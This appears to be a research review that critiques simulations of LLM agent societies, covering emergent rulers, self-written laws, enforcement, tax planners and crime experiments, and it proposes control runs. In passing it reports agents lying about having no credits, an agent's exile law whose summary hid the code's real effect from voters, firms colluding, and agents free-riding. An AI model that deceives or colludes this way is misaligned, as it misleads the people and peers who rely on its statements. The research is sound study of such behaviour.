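Agents that act at random would also end up under a single leader, without fear, foresight or a wish for protection, though more slowly than in the run Dai and colleagues show. Suppose each leader robs another agent chosen at random on one day in three, and a target that is itself a leader submits half the time. With k leaders left, there are an average of k(k − 1)/48 submissions per day, so the expected time to go from nine leaders to one is about 43 days.

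The war at the start is also largely scripted. Dai and colleagues describe the world as scarce, but a day's farming on 10 units of land yields five days' food on average. The prompt nevertheless tells agents with less than 1 unit of food that they have to rob. It also says that farming will not raise their social position, but a successful robbery often will.

The prompt also gives agents Hobbes's psychology, with a strong desire to live in peace and avoid violent death, and includes the phrase "would rather lose your life than suffer slander". It uses Hobbes's word "commonwealth". It advises an agent facing a robber not to concede until it has lost to that robber many times, so an agent that fights, keeps losing and then submits is following these instructions. GPT-3.5's training data surely also included text about Hobbes.

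Different control runs would test each of these explanations.

| Possible reason for the single ruler | Control run |
|---|---|
| The rules permit no other ending | Replace the language model with agents that choose at random |
| The prompt describes the motives and when to submit | Keep the rules but delete those passages |
| The model is retelling Hobbes | Describe the same choices and payoffs in unfamiliar terms |
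| Agents value protection enough to obey | Let subordinates leave, and vary how well rulers protect them |

Only the last explanation is Hobbes's. The program enforces the subordinate's obedience, but Dai and colleagues describe no mechanism that makes a ruler protect anyone. If subordinates stayed only with rulers who protected them, the result would look much more like a social contract.

Dai and colleagues defend the result as robust because a single ruler emerged in all four standard runs, and the main pattern survived most changes to the agents' traits and the population size. They also published their prompts, and they describe the result as "structurally Hobbesian" rather than as evidence about any real society. The robustness tests are good evidence that the ruler did not depend on one lucky setting. But the tests kept the rules that make submission permanent and inherited, and an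 outcome that follows from those rules should survive changes to almost everything else. The memory results do show that the agents' choices affect how quickly they submit.

A similar pattern appears in *MASS* (2026), a system for running simulated social-science studies. Agents that start without a state end up with leaders, and the share of resources they spend on conflict falls from about 23% to below 10%. This result would also be better evidence for a theory of the state if it were compared with a run using random agents.

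Even the full set of controls would not show that the agents in *Artificial Leviathan* prefer a ruler to other arrangements, because submission is the only alliance they can make. Testing for that preference would require letting them also form a defence pact among equals or vote on a law against robbery.

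## Can agents write, adopt and obey their own laws?

The agents in *Artificial Leviathan* could not vote on a law against robbery, but agents on several other platforms can. For a law to have any effect, somebody must propose it, the group must ratify it, members must obey it, and somebody must enforce it against those who don't. The software usually carries out at least one of these steps, so "self-government" can mean anything from writing a constitution to approving an amendment that someone else drafted.

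In *Project Sid* (2024), an early example, the researchers supplied most of the law. They wrote a constitution for agents living in the computer game Minecraft, which required the agents to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest at regular intervals. Twenty-five taxed agents gave their opinions on the tax, a separate "election manager" agent turned these into amendments, and the 25 voted on them. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxation. Each run lasted 20 minutes, with the vote halfway through.

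In *Project Sid*, agents paid about 20% in tax before the vote. In a run with anti-tax campaigners, the amended law set a rate of 5% to 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the researchers collected the same feedback but kept the constitution unchanged, payments stayed the same, so the agents were following the text of the law rather than the campaign. The paper describes no penalty for keeping everything. Still, a signal told the agents when to pay, and a tax rate in a prompt is hard to distinguish from an ordinary instruction. The paper also lists as a limitation that agents trained on human writing cannot show how democracy would arise from nothing.

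### Five towns under one constitution

Agents did much more of the work in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had the same characters, map, tools and founding rules, and differed only in the backing model. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Most of the models were cheaper versions, not their makers' best. Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which built the platform.

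Any agent could submit a proposal at the town hall. It passed once 70% of all agents supported it, including the proposer, so a proposal in a town of ten needed six other votes. An administrator program, also a language model, then carried out the decision by amending the constitution, registering a new tool or removing a resident. The platform supplied the voting rule, the administrator and five founding articles.

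The platform provided no enforcement against crime. Agents could file a complaint at a police station, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* that complaints had no effect and no crime was punished.

| Town | Alive at the end | Articles added | Votes in favour | Crimes per 100 actions | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 98% | 0 | 0.48 |
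| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 55% to 85% | 5.3 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | close to 55% | about 1.4 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | none | high, on few proposals | 4.6 | not defined |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | none | no votes cast | 0.4 | not defined |

The crimes are mainly punches, thefts and arson. The mixed town had 237 crimes, and its rate in the table is an estimate from the separate rates for each model. The paper shows the totals for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns only as curves.

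The Grok town lost all its agents within four days. Agents on this platform die when they run out of energy, which costs credits to recharge, or when the town votes to remove them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and concluded that the agents ran out of energy, so violence probably didn't kill them directly. The GPT-5-mini town also died out, though it had hardly any crime.

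The Gini coefficients are weak evidence of the laws' effect. If ten agents traded by coin toss, as in the random-exchange model, their Gini would average about 0.45 and often differ from that by 0.1, so neither 0.48 nor 0.51 is unusual. The mixed town's Gini of 0.59 covers only its three survivors. The maximum for three agents is 0.67, and 0.59 means the richest held roughly nine-tenths of the credits.

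### Twelve laws on the first day

The Claude town passed twelve measures within its first simulated day, including a tax on inactive agents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, a system of reputation scores and a market for exchanging credits. The agents' prompt had told them to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything, but 98% of the 332 votes they cast on 58 proposals over the 15 days were in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard any approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping.

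The voting rule may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passed automatically with its sixth vote, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes, which suggests that voting often closed before everyone had taken part. If so, up to three opponents per proposal could have gone uncounted. Keeping the ballot open until all nine other agents had voted would show whether this happened.

The prompts also gave the Claude agents the idea of legislating and many of the topics. Flora, the agent that proposed the inactivity tax, had instructions to push for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution" and to make doing nothing expensive. Other agents had instructions to propose controversial laws, or to submit more proposals than anyone else. One founding article already required verifiable evidence for any claim of progress, which is close to the rule on testable claims.

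But the agents in the other towns received the same instructions and did much less with them. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but all its members broke a founding article that makes voting a duty and silence a violation, because none of them voted on the submitted proposals.

### Did the agents obey?

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether agents obeyed the agents' own articles. The absence of crime in the Claude town shows that agents obeyed the designers' prohibitions, not that they obeyed the 32 new articles. Emergence AI has released the logs, so someone could check whether inactive agents ever paid the tax.

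It is unclear whether the founding rules prohibit deception. Akkil and colleagues list it among the explicitly prohibited acts in one passage but write in another that it breaks no explicit rule. If it is prohibited, the most orderly town was not law-abiding. That was the Claude town, which had more confirmed deception than any other. In 18 messages, an agent there claimed to have no credits and asked for help while the ledger showed that it had some. These messages come from only a few episodes, because an agent often sent the same claim to several neighbours.

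Obedience also seemed to depend on the other agents in the town. Kade, a character run by Claude in both the Claude town and the mixed town, committed no crimes in the first. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice, its only offences in 4,122 actions. Grok agents committed 4.6 crimes per 100 actions in their own town but only 0.4 in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the calmer majority restrained them.

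The difference in Grok's roles could explain part of the change. In the mixed town, Grok played a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. In its own town, it also played Anchor, a "conflict mediator" whose prompt tells it to "manufacture productive conflict" and recommends physical confrontations. A fair comparison would use only the three characters that Grok played in both towns.

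### How many runs?

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each town "several times" with a consistent overall outcome, and that they report one representative run of each. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who worked from the released material, write that there was one run per model. Either way, only one run per town is available to examine.

One run is too few to separate the effect of the model from chance, because the ten agents in a town react to one another and so don't count as ten independent tests. In the Grok town, the first punch led to a punch in return within the same minute, and threats and a theft followed within about an hour. A town with the same model could develop quite differently if nobody threw the first punch.

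Hyland-Wood and colleagues found this kind of variation when they rebuilt the town with a later Grok model. The original engine is not public, so they wrote their own from the published prompts and logs. Their version had fewer tools, and each run lasted two or three days. Under one set of rules, five runs of the same town had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, so a researcher who published only the last run could have reported a peaceful society.

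The difference between 32 new articles in one town and none in another may well recur in new runs, especially if the unpublished runs were as consistent as Akkil and colleagues say. The smaller differences, such as 15 articles against 12, have no such support. Publishing the outcomes of all the runs would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Adding a punishment

Hyland-Wood and colleagues used their version of the town to add the missing step, enforcement. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and if the platform found the report proven, it punished the offender immediately by taking away influence, which determined an agent's pay. The agents supplied only the reports. (Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping system that some of the experiments used as proof, and all three worked on the rules it enforces.)

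The punishments did little to deter the agents that received them. In ten runs where agents could report from anywhere, the platform imposed 57 punishments, and the offender committed another crime after 49 of them, typically within an hour of simulated time. Seven of the eight exceptions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

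Anchor, which was instructed to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Being reported is a sign of success for such an agent, so its behavior is a poor test of whether LLM agents in general respond to punishment. The other nine characters may have responded, since they committed 28 crimes in the five runs where a report might fail for lack of proof and 11 in the five where the prompt said that every reported crime would be proven.

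Intimidation also gained an agent more influence than it could expect to lose. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculated that each act gained 80 points of influence and that a proven report took away 210. Only about a third of crimes were reported, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven. Testing a larger penalty would show whether Anchor ignored the punishment because of its role or because the penalty was too small.

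When the software instead blocked every attempted crime, no crimes occurred, but the agents kept attempting them. The block was a software limit, like the cap on conversations in the Pokhara town.

### Laws written as code

In a shared fishery, writing the law into the program can make it impossible for agents to disobey. The fishery comes from GovSim, a 2024 simulation that tested whether LLM agents can share a resource without exhausting it. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, 43 of GovSim's 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse.

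In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents govern such a fishery for 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish per round, and one that falls short and has no savings starves and leaves the game for good. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity of 100. A full lake can therefore supply 50 fish every round, more than the 35 that five agents need, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100.

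After each catch, the agents discuss the situation and may write laws as short Python programs. A law can cap catches, move fish between accounts, set penalties or remove a member. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the world and returns faulty ones for up to two repairs. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the proposal and a list of its immediate effects, and decide by majority vote. The software, not the agents, enforces every enacted law in each later round and confiscates catches above the limit. Rehm notes that in earlier systems such as NomicLaw, agents voted on rules that were never carried out.

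Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, and counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Fishery | Fish available per round in the end | Fish needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

(In the tight fishery, all five can survive if they save enough fish in the early rounds, when the lake is still large.)

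Under abundance, laws raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 of 40 runs to 30. All five members remained in at least 29 of those 30 runs. The statistical support is modest. Only the group with laws succeeded in 12 matched pairs of runs, and only the group without laws succeeded in three. This gives a p-value of 0.035, or 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for four of the nine additional successes, since it failed every run without laws and succeeded in four of five with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, succeeding once instead of three times.

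Under fatal scarcity, the lake eventually supplies 28 fish per round, which is enough for four agents but not five. Unless the agents have resources from outside the lake, they must exile at least one agent to survive.

### Exile on the ballot

In the fatal fishery, the agents wrote and voted on 118 proposals whose listed effects included removing a named member, and passed two. Rehm concludes that the obstacle was ratifying this remedy, not thinking of it.

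That is only part of the explanation. Of the 118 proposals, 91 would have removed two or more members at once, although removing one early could have been enough, so voters may have had reasons other than sentiment or self-interest to reject most of these. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, all of the exile laws took effect, but only 15% of those runs succeeded. The dictators also passed fewer laws overall than the majorities did, so this version doesn't isolate the effect of the vote either.

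The only success with voting under fatal scarcity came from a law that removed four of the five members. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed it and was one of the four. The law passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favor came from members it removed. The remaining agent lived comfortably to round 12, which counted as a success because nobody starved. The law was described as a temporary measure with a fair lottery, but its code contained neither a lottery nor any step to bring members back. Voters could not have checked this because they saw a summary and not the code.

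Agents were more willing to support exile before they knew who would be exiled. Almost all the exile laws were written without names, and the test run then showed whom the rule would select. In runs of the fatal fishery without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own proposal 66% of the time when it selected others and 19% of the time when it selected them.

Rehm tested the wording of the ballot by taking a law from one of the runs and changing when the removal it called for would take effect. Models approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named an immediate victim and 55% when the removal would happen in a possible future crisis. When the ballot gave only the number of immediate victims, they approved it 15% of the time, so delay mattered more than anonymity. When voters saw the full code, approval fell for both versions but the gap remained.

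Some of this preference for delayed removal is reasonable, because deferred laws often never lead to a removal. In the actual games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim, compared with 24 of the 66 that deferred the removal. When Rehm added a line saying that the deferred law would remove a particular agent, approval fell from 55% to 33%, which closed about half the gap.

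A sentence added to the prompt could affect votes even more. When scarcity was fatal, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time with no added text, 91% after a note praising duty to the community, and 2.5% after a note encouraging self-interest. A note requiring a documented violation and a prior warning before removal lowered support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a note that the exiled agent would die. The proposed law met none of the note's requirements, so voters who rejected it were arguably treating the note as a higher law and obeying it.

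Exile was largely unnecessary when the group started with 100 fish in a common treasury. Of 40 runs, 11 succeeded, ten of them with all five members. The treasury could cover a shortfall of seven fish per round for 14 rounds, which was longer than the game. But agents had to pass a law to distribute the fish, and most groups did not do this well enough to survive.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

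Sanctions that members impose on each other are a harder test, because the enforcer has to give something up. The public goods experiment mentioned earlier, from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested models from 2024 and early 2025 in a game that economists had already run with people. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joins one of two groups and then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members.

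If all seven agents join one group and contribute everything, each receives 32 tokens instead of keeping 20. But each token an agent contributes returns only 0.23 tokens to that agent, so it earns more by contributing nothing and sharing in what the others contribute. In one group, members can respond by spending a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. The other group has no sanctions. The platform supplies both sets of rules, and the agents choose which group to join, whether to contribute and whether to use sanctions.

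| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | close to none at the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
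| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Four of the five free-rode at least some of the time, which none of the ordinary models did, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. One o1-mini agent explained that its group had no means of enforcing cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff.

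Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can harm cooperation, but they mostly compare different models, which also differ in training. Only o3-mini was tested at several levels of reasoning. Its average contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 with more reasoning, although free-riding was also highest at the top level. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning each come from a single run.

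The agents also used sanctions differently from people. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. A reward here only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens. Agents running o3-mini at high reasoning punished the most and earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone.

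Reasoning had the opposite effect in Rehm's fishery. Extended reasoning raised the success rate under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and the share of proposals that agents passed from 24% to 62%. All 11 successes involved removing members. This comparison is cleaner because it mostly used the same models with and without extended reasoning.

The two games reward different things, which may explain the contradiction. In the public goods game, an agent that reasons carefully about its own payoff finds that contributing lowers it. In the fishery, a law binds everyone, so a self-interested agent can gain by voting for a limit that it would never keep to alone. One could test this explanation by letting agents in the public goods game vote on whether to make contributions compulsory. If the explanation is right, the models that free-ride most when giving is voluntary should still vote for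 compulsory contributions.

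## Can agent societies be used to test taxes, laws and forms of government?

A researcher can also write the law and watch how the agents respond. Governments can rarely try out a tax on half a country or suspend labour law for four months, so a simulated population that reacted as people do would be very useful. But if the designer has specified the agents' reaction in advance, the simulation only works out the consequences of that assumption.

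### A planner and a hundred workers

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, tested income taxes. One agent, the planner, sets the tax rates, and 100 worker agents choose how many hours a week to work. In the main experiments, they all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Each worker has a persona and a fixed skill level drawn from a distribution that matches US census data. One worker is a 32-year-old founder who feels that higher taxes punish success, and another is a teacher who sees taxes as a civic duty. A worker's income is skill multiplied by hours, and the program divides all tax revenue equally among the workers.

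Each worker tries to maximize its utility, a score that rises with income and falls with hours:

utility = (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψ × l^δ

Here c is income after tax and l is hours worked. The designers choose η, which sets how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, and ψ and δ, which set how unpleasant long hours are. In a second version, a worker also loses a fixed amount of utility if the language model, playing the persona, judges the taxes unsatisfactory. The planner tries to maximize social welfare, which is calculated by dividing each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income and adding the results, so low earners count for more.

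### The Saez formula

Karten and colleagues compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate, the tax on one more dollar, at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

- G is the value that society places on a dollar for people above that income, compared with a dollar for the average person.
- a describes how quickly the population thins out at higher incomes. If a is 2 throughout the top, a quarter as many people earn above $200,000 as above $100,000.
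- e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's earnings rise when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%.

If G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the best rate is 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 44%.

The formula balances a gain against a loss. Suppose the government raises the rate within a narrow band of income. Everyone above the band pays more, but their marginal rate is unchanged, so they have no new reason to work less. Redistributing each dollar they pay is worth a net 80 cents to society, because the payers' loss counts for 20 cents. People inside the band keep less of each extra dollar, so they earn less and pay less tax. For every dollar raised, the government loses a × e × rate/(1 − rate) dollars this way. That loss is 43 cents at a rate of 30%, 80 cents at 44% and $1.50 at 60%, so it equals the gain at 44%.

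If people respond half as strongly to taxes (e = 0.25), the best rate rises to 62%. Setting a real tax therefore requires knowing how strongly real people respond.

### How well the planner did

In the main comparison, which used the seven US tax brackets and the satisfaction penalty, the planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than the actual US rates, and the schedule labelled "Saez" produced 114% more. The planner therefore reached about 90% of the Saez schedule's welfare, although according to the paper's abstract it improved on Saez. The Saez schedule also did better than the planner's in a simpler version with three brackets and no penalty.

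With seven brackets, Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity, so they made the benchmark by trying variations on the planner's own schedule and keeping the best one. Because the search kept only improvements, the benchmark should always do at least as well as the planner. The comparison shows how much better the planner could have done with a similar schedule, but a very different schedule might be better than both.

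The 93% gain over the US rates may come largely from the satisfaction penalty. The penalty is large enough to halve a worker's utility when taxes are one bracket away from what the worker's persona wants. Removing it then raises the worker's utility by 100%, even if income and hours stay the same. For the one worker whose utility the paper traces over time, the final schedule removed almost the whole penalty. Comparing the share of satisfied workers under each schedule would show how much of the gain the penalty explains.

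### Learned behaviour or a written formula?

In the version without the penalty, the designers' utility function already determines how a worker should respond to a tax. In the simplest case, where η is 0, the elasticity is 1/(δ − 1), so a designer who sets δ to 3 has chosen the elasticity of 0.5 in the example above. The prompts also include guidance for workers on how to improve. In one example, the guidance is that working less lowered the worker's utility, so it needs to work more than ten hours.

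Agreement with Saez therefore mainly tests whether language models can find the top of a curve by trial and error. That is useful to know about a model that might one day set prices or fees, but it isn't evidence of how Americans respond to taxes.

The personas' judgements are more likely to reflect something the model learned from human writing. Teachers stayed satisfied over a wide range of hours, while entrepreneurs became dissatisfied above 50 hours a week, when extra work pushed them into higher tax rates. But in the one judgement the paper prints, the entrepreneur checks the taxes against two numerical targets: keeping at least 65% of the next dollar and paying less than 25% overall. The paper doesn't explain where these targets come from. A better test of learned behaviour would drop the utility function, describe only the worker's life, wage and taxes, and compare the change in hours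 with what people did after a real tax reform.

### Two voters against one

In another version, the workers elect a planner every tax year. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third's utility stayed about 25% below theirs. Karten and colleagues see this as a majority exploiting a minority.

Nobody wrote that alliance into the prompts, but the designers did supply majority rule, which lets any two of three voters defeat the third. The third worker might also have had a lower skill level and done worse under any planner. Rerunning the election with three equally skilled workers would separate these explanations. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who won.

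### A thousand dollars a month

Researchers can use AgentSociety, the 2025 platform mentioned earlier for its 10,000 agents, to test policies that have also been tried on people. *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used it to study a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. The study modelled its agents on the residents of a US city and simulated ten years, with every agent receiving $1,000 a month in one version and no payment in the other. The agents that received the payment spent more and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire.

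Piao and colleagues compared these results with a real trial. According to the University of Toronto, 1,000 people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Spending also rose in the trial, and Piao and colleagues report that depression fell. They call the match qualitative, arguing that human behaviour is too variable for exact agreement. They do quantify the match in the same paper for a simulated hurricane, where daily visits differed from the real record by 12.73% on average.

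As with the tariff test in *Shachi*, matching directions are weak evidence, especially since few people would expect free money to reduce spending. The trial's less obvious results would be a harder test. The 19th (2024) reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. The drop was 2.8 hours for single parents, and OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports no significant change for other recipients. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' well-being was higher in the first year but then returned to the control group's level. The comparison by Piao and colleagues covers neither working hours nor the fading of this gain in well-being. If their agents were still less depressed after several years, the simulation would have failed to reproduce one of the trial's main findings.

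A simulation can also get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a 20,000-agent simulation of a 2010 Facebook experiment. As in the original, a message that mentioned social connections raised voter turnout more than a plain one, but the effect was much stronger than among people.

The trial is also limited as a check because it gave money to 1,000 people in a large economy that otherwise stayed the same, while the simulated payment went to everybody. A payment to everybody could change prices and wages across the economy, and somebody would have to fund it. A simulated society could help to explore these effects, but a trial with 1,000 recipients cannot show whether the simulation gets them right.

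### Crime in one scene

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond to criminal law. They created 10,000 agents for each of four unnamed countries, using national statistics on income, education, drug use and other traits. Each agent faced a scene with two legal options and one illegal one, such as stealing from a luxury shop or attacking someone with a bottle in a bar. The table compares the number of agents who chose the crime with the real number of crimes per 10,000 people.

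| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, real rate | 135 | 157 | 1 | 4 |
| Theft, Qwen2.5-72B | 116 | 179 | 3 | 28 |
| Theft, Llama 3.3 70B | 103 | 159 | 10 | 241 |
| Assault, real rate | 26 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Assault, Qwen2.5-72B | 25 | 22 | 1 | 217 |
| Assault, Llama 3.3 70B | 1,199 | 713 | 3,624 | 4,100 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulated rates largely match the real ones, and Qwen's rates are close in the first three countries. They attribute the higher simulated rates in Country D to crimes that go unrecorded there. But with Llama, 41% of Country D's agents attacked someone, which unrecorded crime can hardly explain.

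Even the close matches are hard to interpret, because the two rates measure different things. A real crime rate depends on both how often people get into tempting or violent situations and what they do in them. The simulation puts every agent into one such situation, once, so even if its agents behaved exactly like people, there would be no reason to expect the two rates to match.

Wang and colleagues also varied what agents believed about punishment. With Qwen in Country A, crime rose sharply when agents were told that people rarely got into trouble, and fell as the threatened punishment grew. Once serious consequences were likely, no agent committed any of the three crimes. The direction is plausible, but a legislator who relied on this result would wrongly conclude that a credible threat of serious punishment can abolish crime, since people still commit crimes that carry long prison sentences.

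### A company and three workers

*Law in Silico* also includes a smaller experiment, in which the strategies are more interesting than the numbers. A company tries to maximize profit, and three workers try to protect their pay, hours and safety. They act twice a month for four simulated months. Separate language-model calls determine the outcome of each action, judge lawsuits and write new laws. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment six times under each set of rules.

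Without laws, the workers protested and went on strike, and the company offered some of them bonuses to divide them. It tried this eight times across the six runs, and in seven cases fewer than two workers kept protesting. When the legislature could pass laws, it closed loopholes as workers sued, and the company switched to practices the law did not yet cover.

The workers' average welfare score was 67.5 with evolving laws and 58.8 without. If the reported spreads describe differences between runs, a gap this large would occur about one time in six even if the laws made no difference. Welfare fell from 74.7 to 69.6 when lawsuits were made costly, but the evidence for an effect there is even weaker.

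Corruption had a clearer effect on behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave every ruling or law that favoured the workers a 70% chance of being reversed. The workers then filed about half as many lawsuits (3.7 per run instead of 7), while the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. The reversal rule guarantees that the workers lose more cases, but the agents decided how often to sue. Someone drafting a law could use such a simulation to look for loopholes. A loophole that an agent finds can be checked by reading the draft, even if the agent doesn't resemble a real company.

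### Rules with fines attached

Testing a law requires fewer assumptions when the law is meant for AI agents. In the Cournot markets described earlier, pairs of agents often divided the products between them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared 90 runs without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and 90 with a ban that a program enforced with penalties.

Severe market division occurred in 50% of runs without a rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. The difference between no rule and the written ban is five runs and could easily be chance. With GPT-5 Mini, collusion was somewhat worse under the written ban. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

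The enforcing program is ordinary code. After each round, it checks whether each firm is concentrating on one product and, for each product, whether one firm dominates the market. A firm that shows these signs first receives a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort a suspension from the market. Firms can return to good standing by competing again. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

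Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters a firm if the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least the gain from collusion. In the version of the game worked through earlier, a firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. A 35% fine on its profit of 1,800 is 630, which would deter the firm if the program caught it at least 57% of the time. A 75% fine would deter it if the program caught it at least 26% of the time.

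Fines may have worked here, when penalties had so little effect in the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt, because the firms had been told to make money and the fines took money away. The town's main offender had been told to create conflict.

The program fines firms for specialization and concentration, and the study measures collusion by the same two features, so the firms could have learned to avoid those signs while still producing too little. Their total profit fell by 16%, but this includes the fines, so it doesn't show that customers paid less. Comparing prices across the three conditions would show whether they did. Agents under enforcement also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, so a version with notices but no fines would show how much of the effect came from the fines.

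### Historical governments as team structures

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, used historical governments as plans for organizing teams of agents. Each plan sets who proposes, who reviews and who carries out the work. The teams worked on 23 short office tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars. The table shows their average scores, in percent, with three models.

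| Form of government | Structure of the team | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One agent works alone | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of specialists | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Longer chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | A reviewer can send plans back; six ministries carry them out | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
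| United States | Five checkpoints, each able to end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Four domains work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters decide on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Fei and colleagues emphasize that the best and worst forms differ by more than 57 percentage points on a single model. For MiniMax, the 57.1-point gap is between Tang China and the agent working alone, while the best and worst governments differ by 45.2 points. For Kimi and Gemini, the gaps of 58.6 and 60.5 points are between two governments.

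A different form scored highest with each model. On a second benchmark of 104 longer tasks, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points, and the simple chains scored highest. Each score comes from one pass through the tasks, so small differences mean little.

The Tang team shows that the same structure can help one model and badly hurt another. Its reviewer sent weak plans back for improvement, and with MiniMax no task scored zero. With Kimi, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved a plan. Kimi may also have had a technical problem with the short tasks. Working alone, it scored zero on 18 of them, yet it was the strongest of the three models on the longer benchmark. If so, the scores in Kimi's column partly reflect which structures happened to avoid that problem.

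For people building teams of agents, these results suggest limiting how often a reviewer can reject the same work and retesting a structure whenever the model changes. They have no bearing on whether the Tang dynasty governed better than Athens, because the teams had no subjects to tax, no rivals for power and no rulers to replace. Every member was also working on the same task, so the email and calendar work didn't test how a structure handles conflicts between people who want different things, as real governments must.

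Fei and colleagues describe the historical forms as templates, not literal equivalents of agent teams. But the agents' prompts also included a persona from the historical institution, so the study doesn't fully isolate even the effect of the structure. Running the same teams with neutral job titles would show whether the scores depend on who reviews whom or on the historical roles.

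## How much of the pattern comes from the model, the prompt or the training text?

At least six things, including the wording of the prompt, can produce a pattern in an agent society even when the social process under study is absent, and each needs a different control.

| Possible source | Control | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Environment rules | Put random or rule-following actors in the same world | AIvilization's education bar lets about 28% of agents qualify however hard they study |
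| Available actions | Add or remove an action | Agents in *Artificial Leviathan* can submit to a ruler but can't form an alliance of equals |
| Prompt wording | Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | The *Artificial Leviathan* prompt uses Hobbes's own vocabulary |
| Backing model | Swap the model and keep everything else | A different model raised the share of Pokhara agents changing fifth from 21% to about 34% |
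| Chance | Repeat the run with new random numbers | Five runs of one rebuilt town had between 2 and 123 crimes |
| Knowledge of the theory | Disguise the scenario, or change the payoffs so that the famous result no longer pays | GPT-3.5 had surely read about Hobbes |

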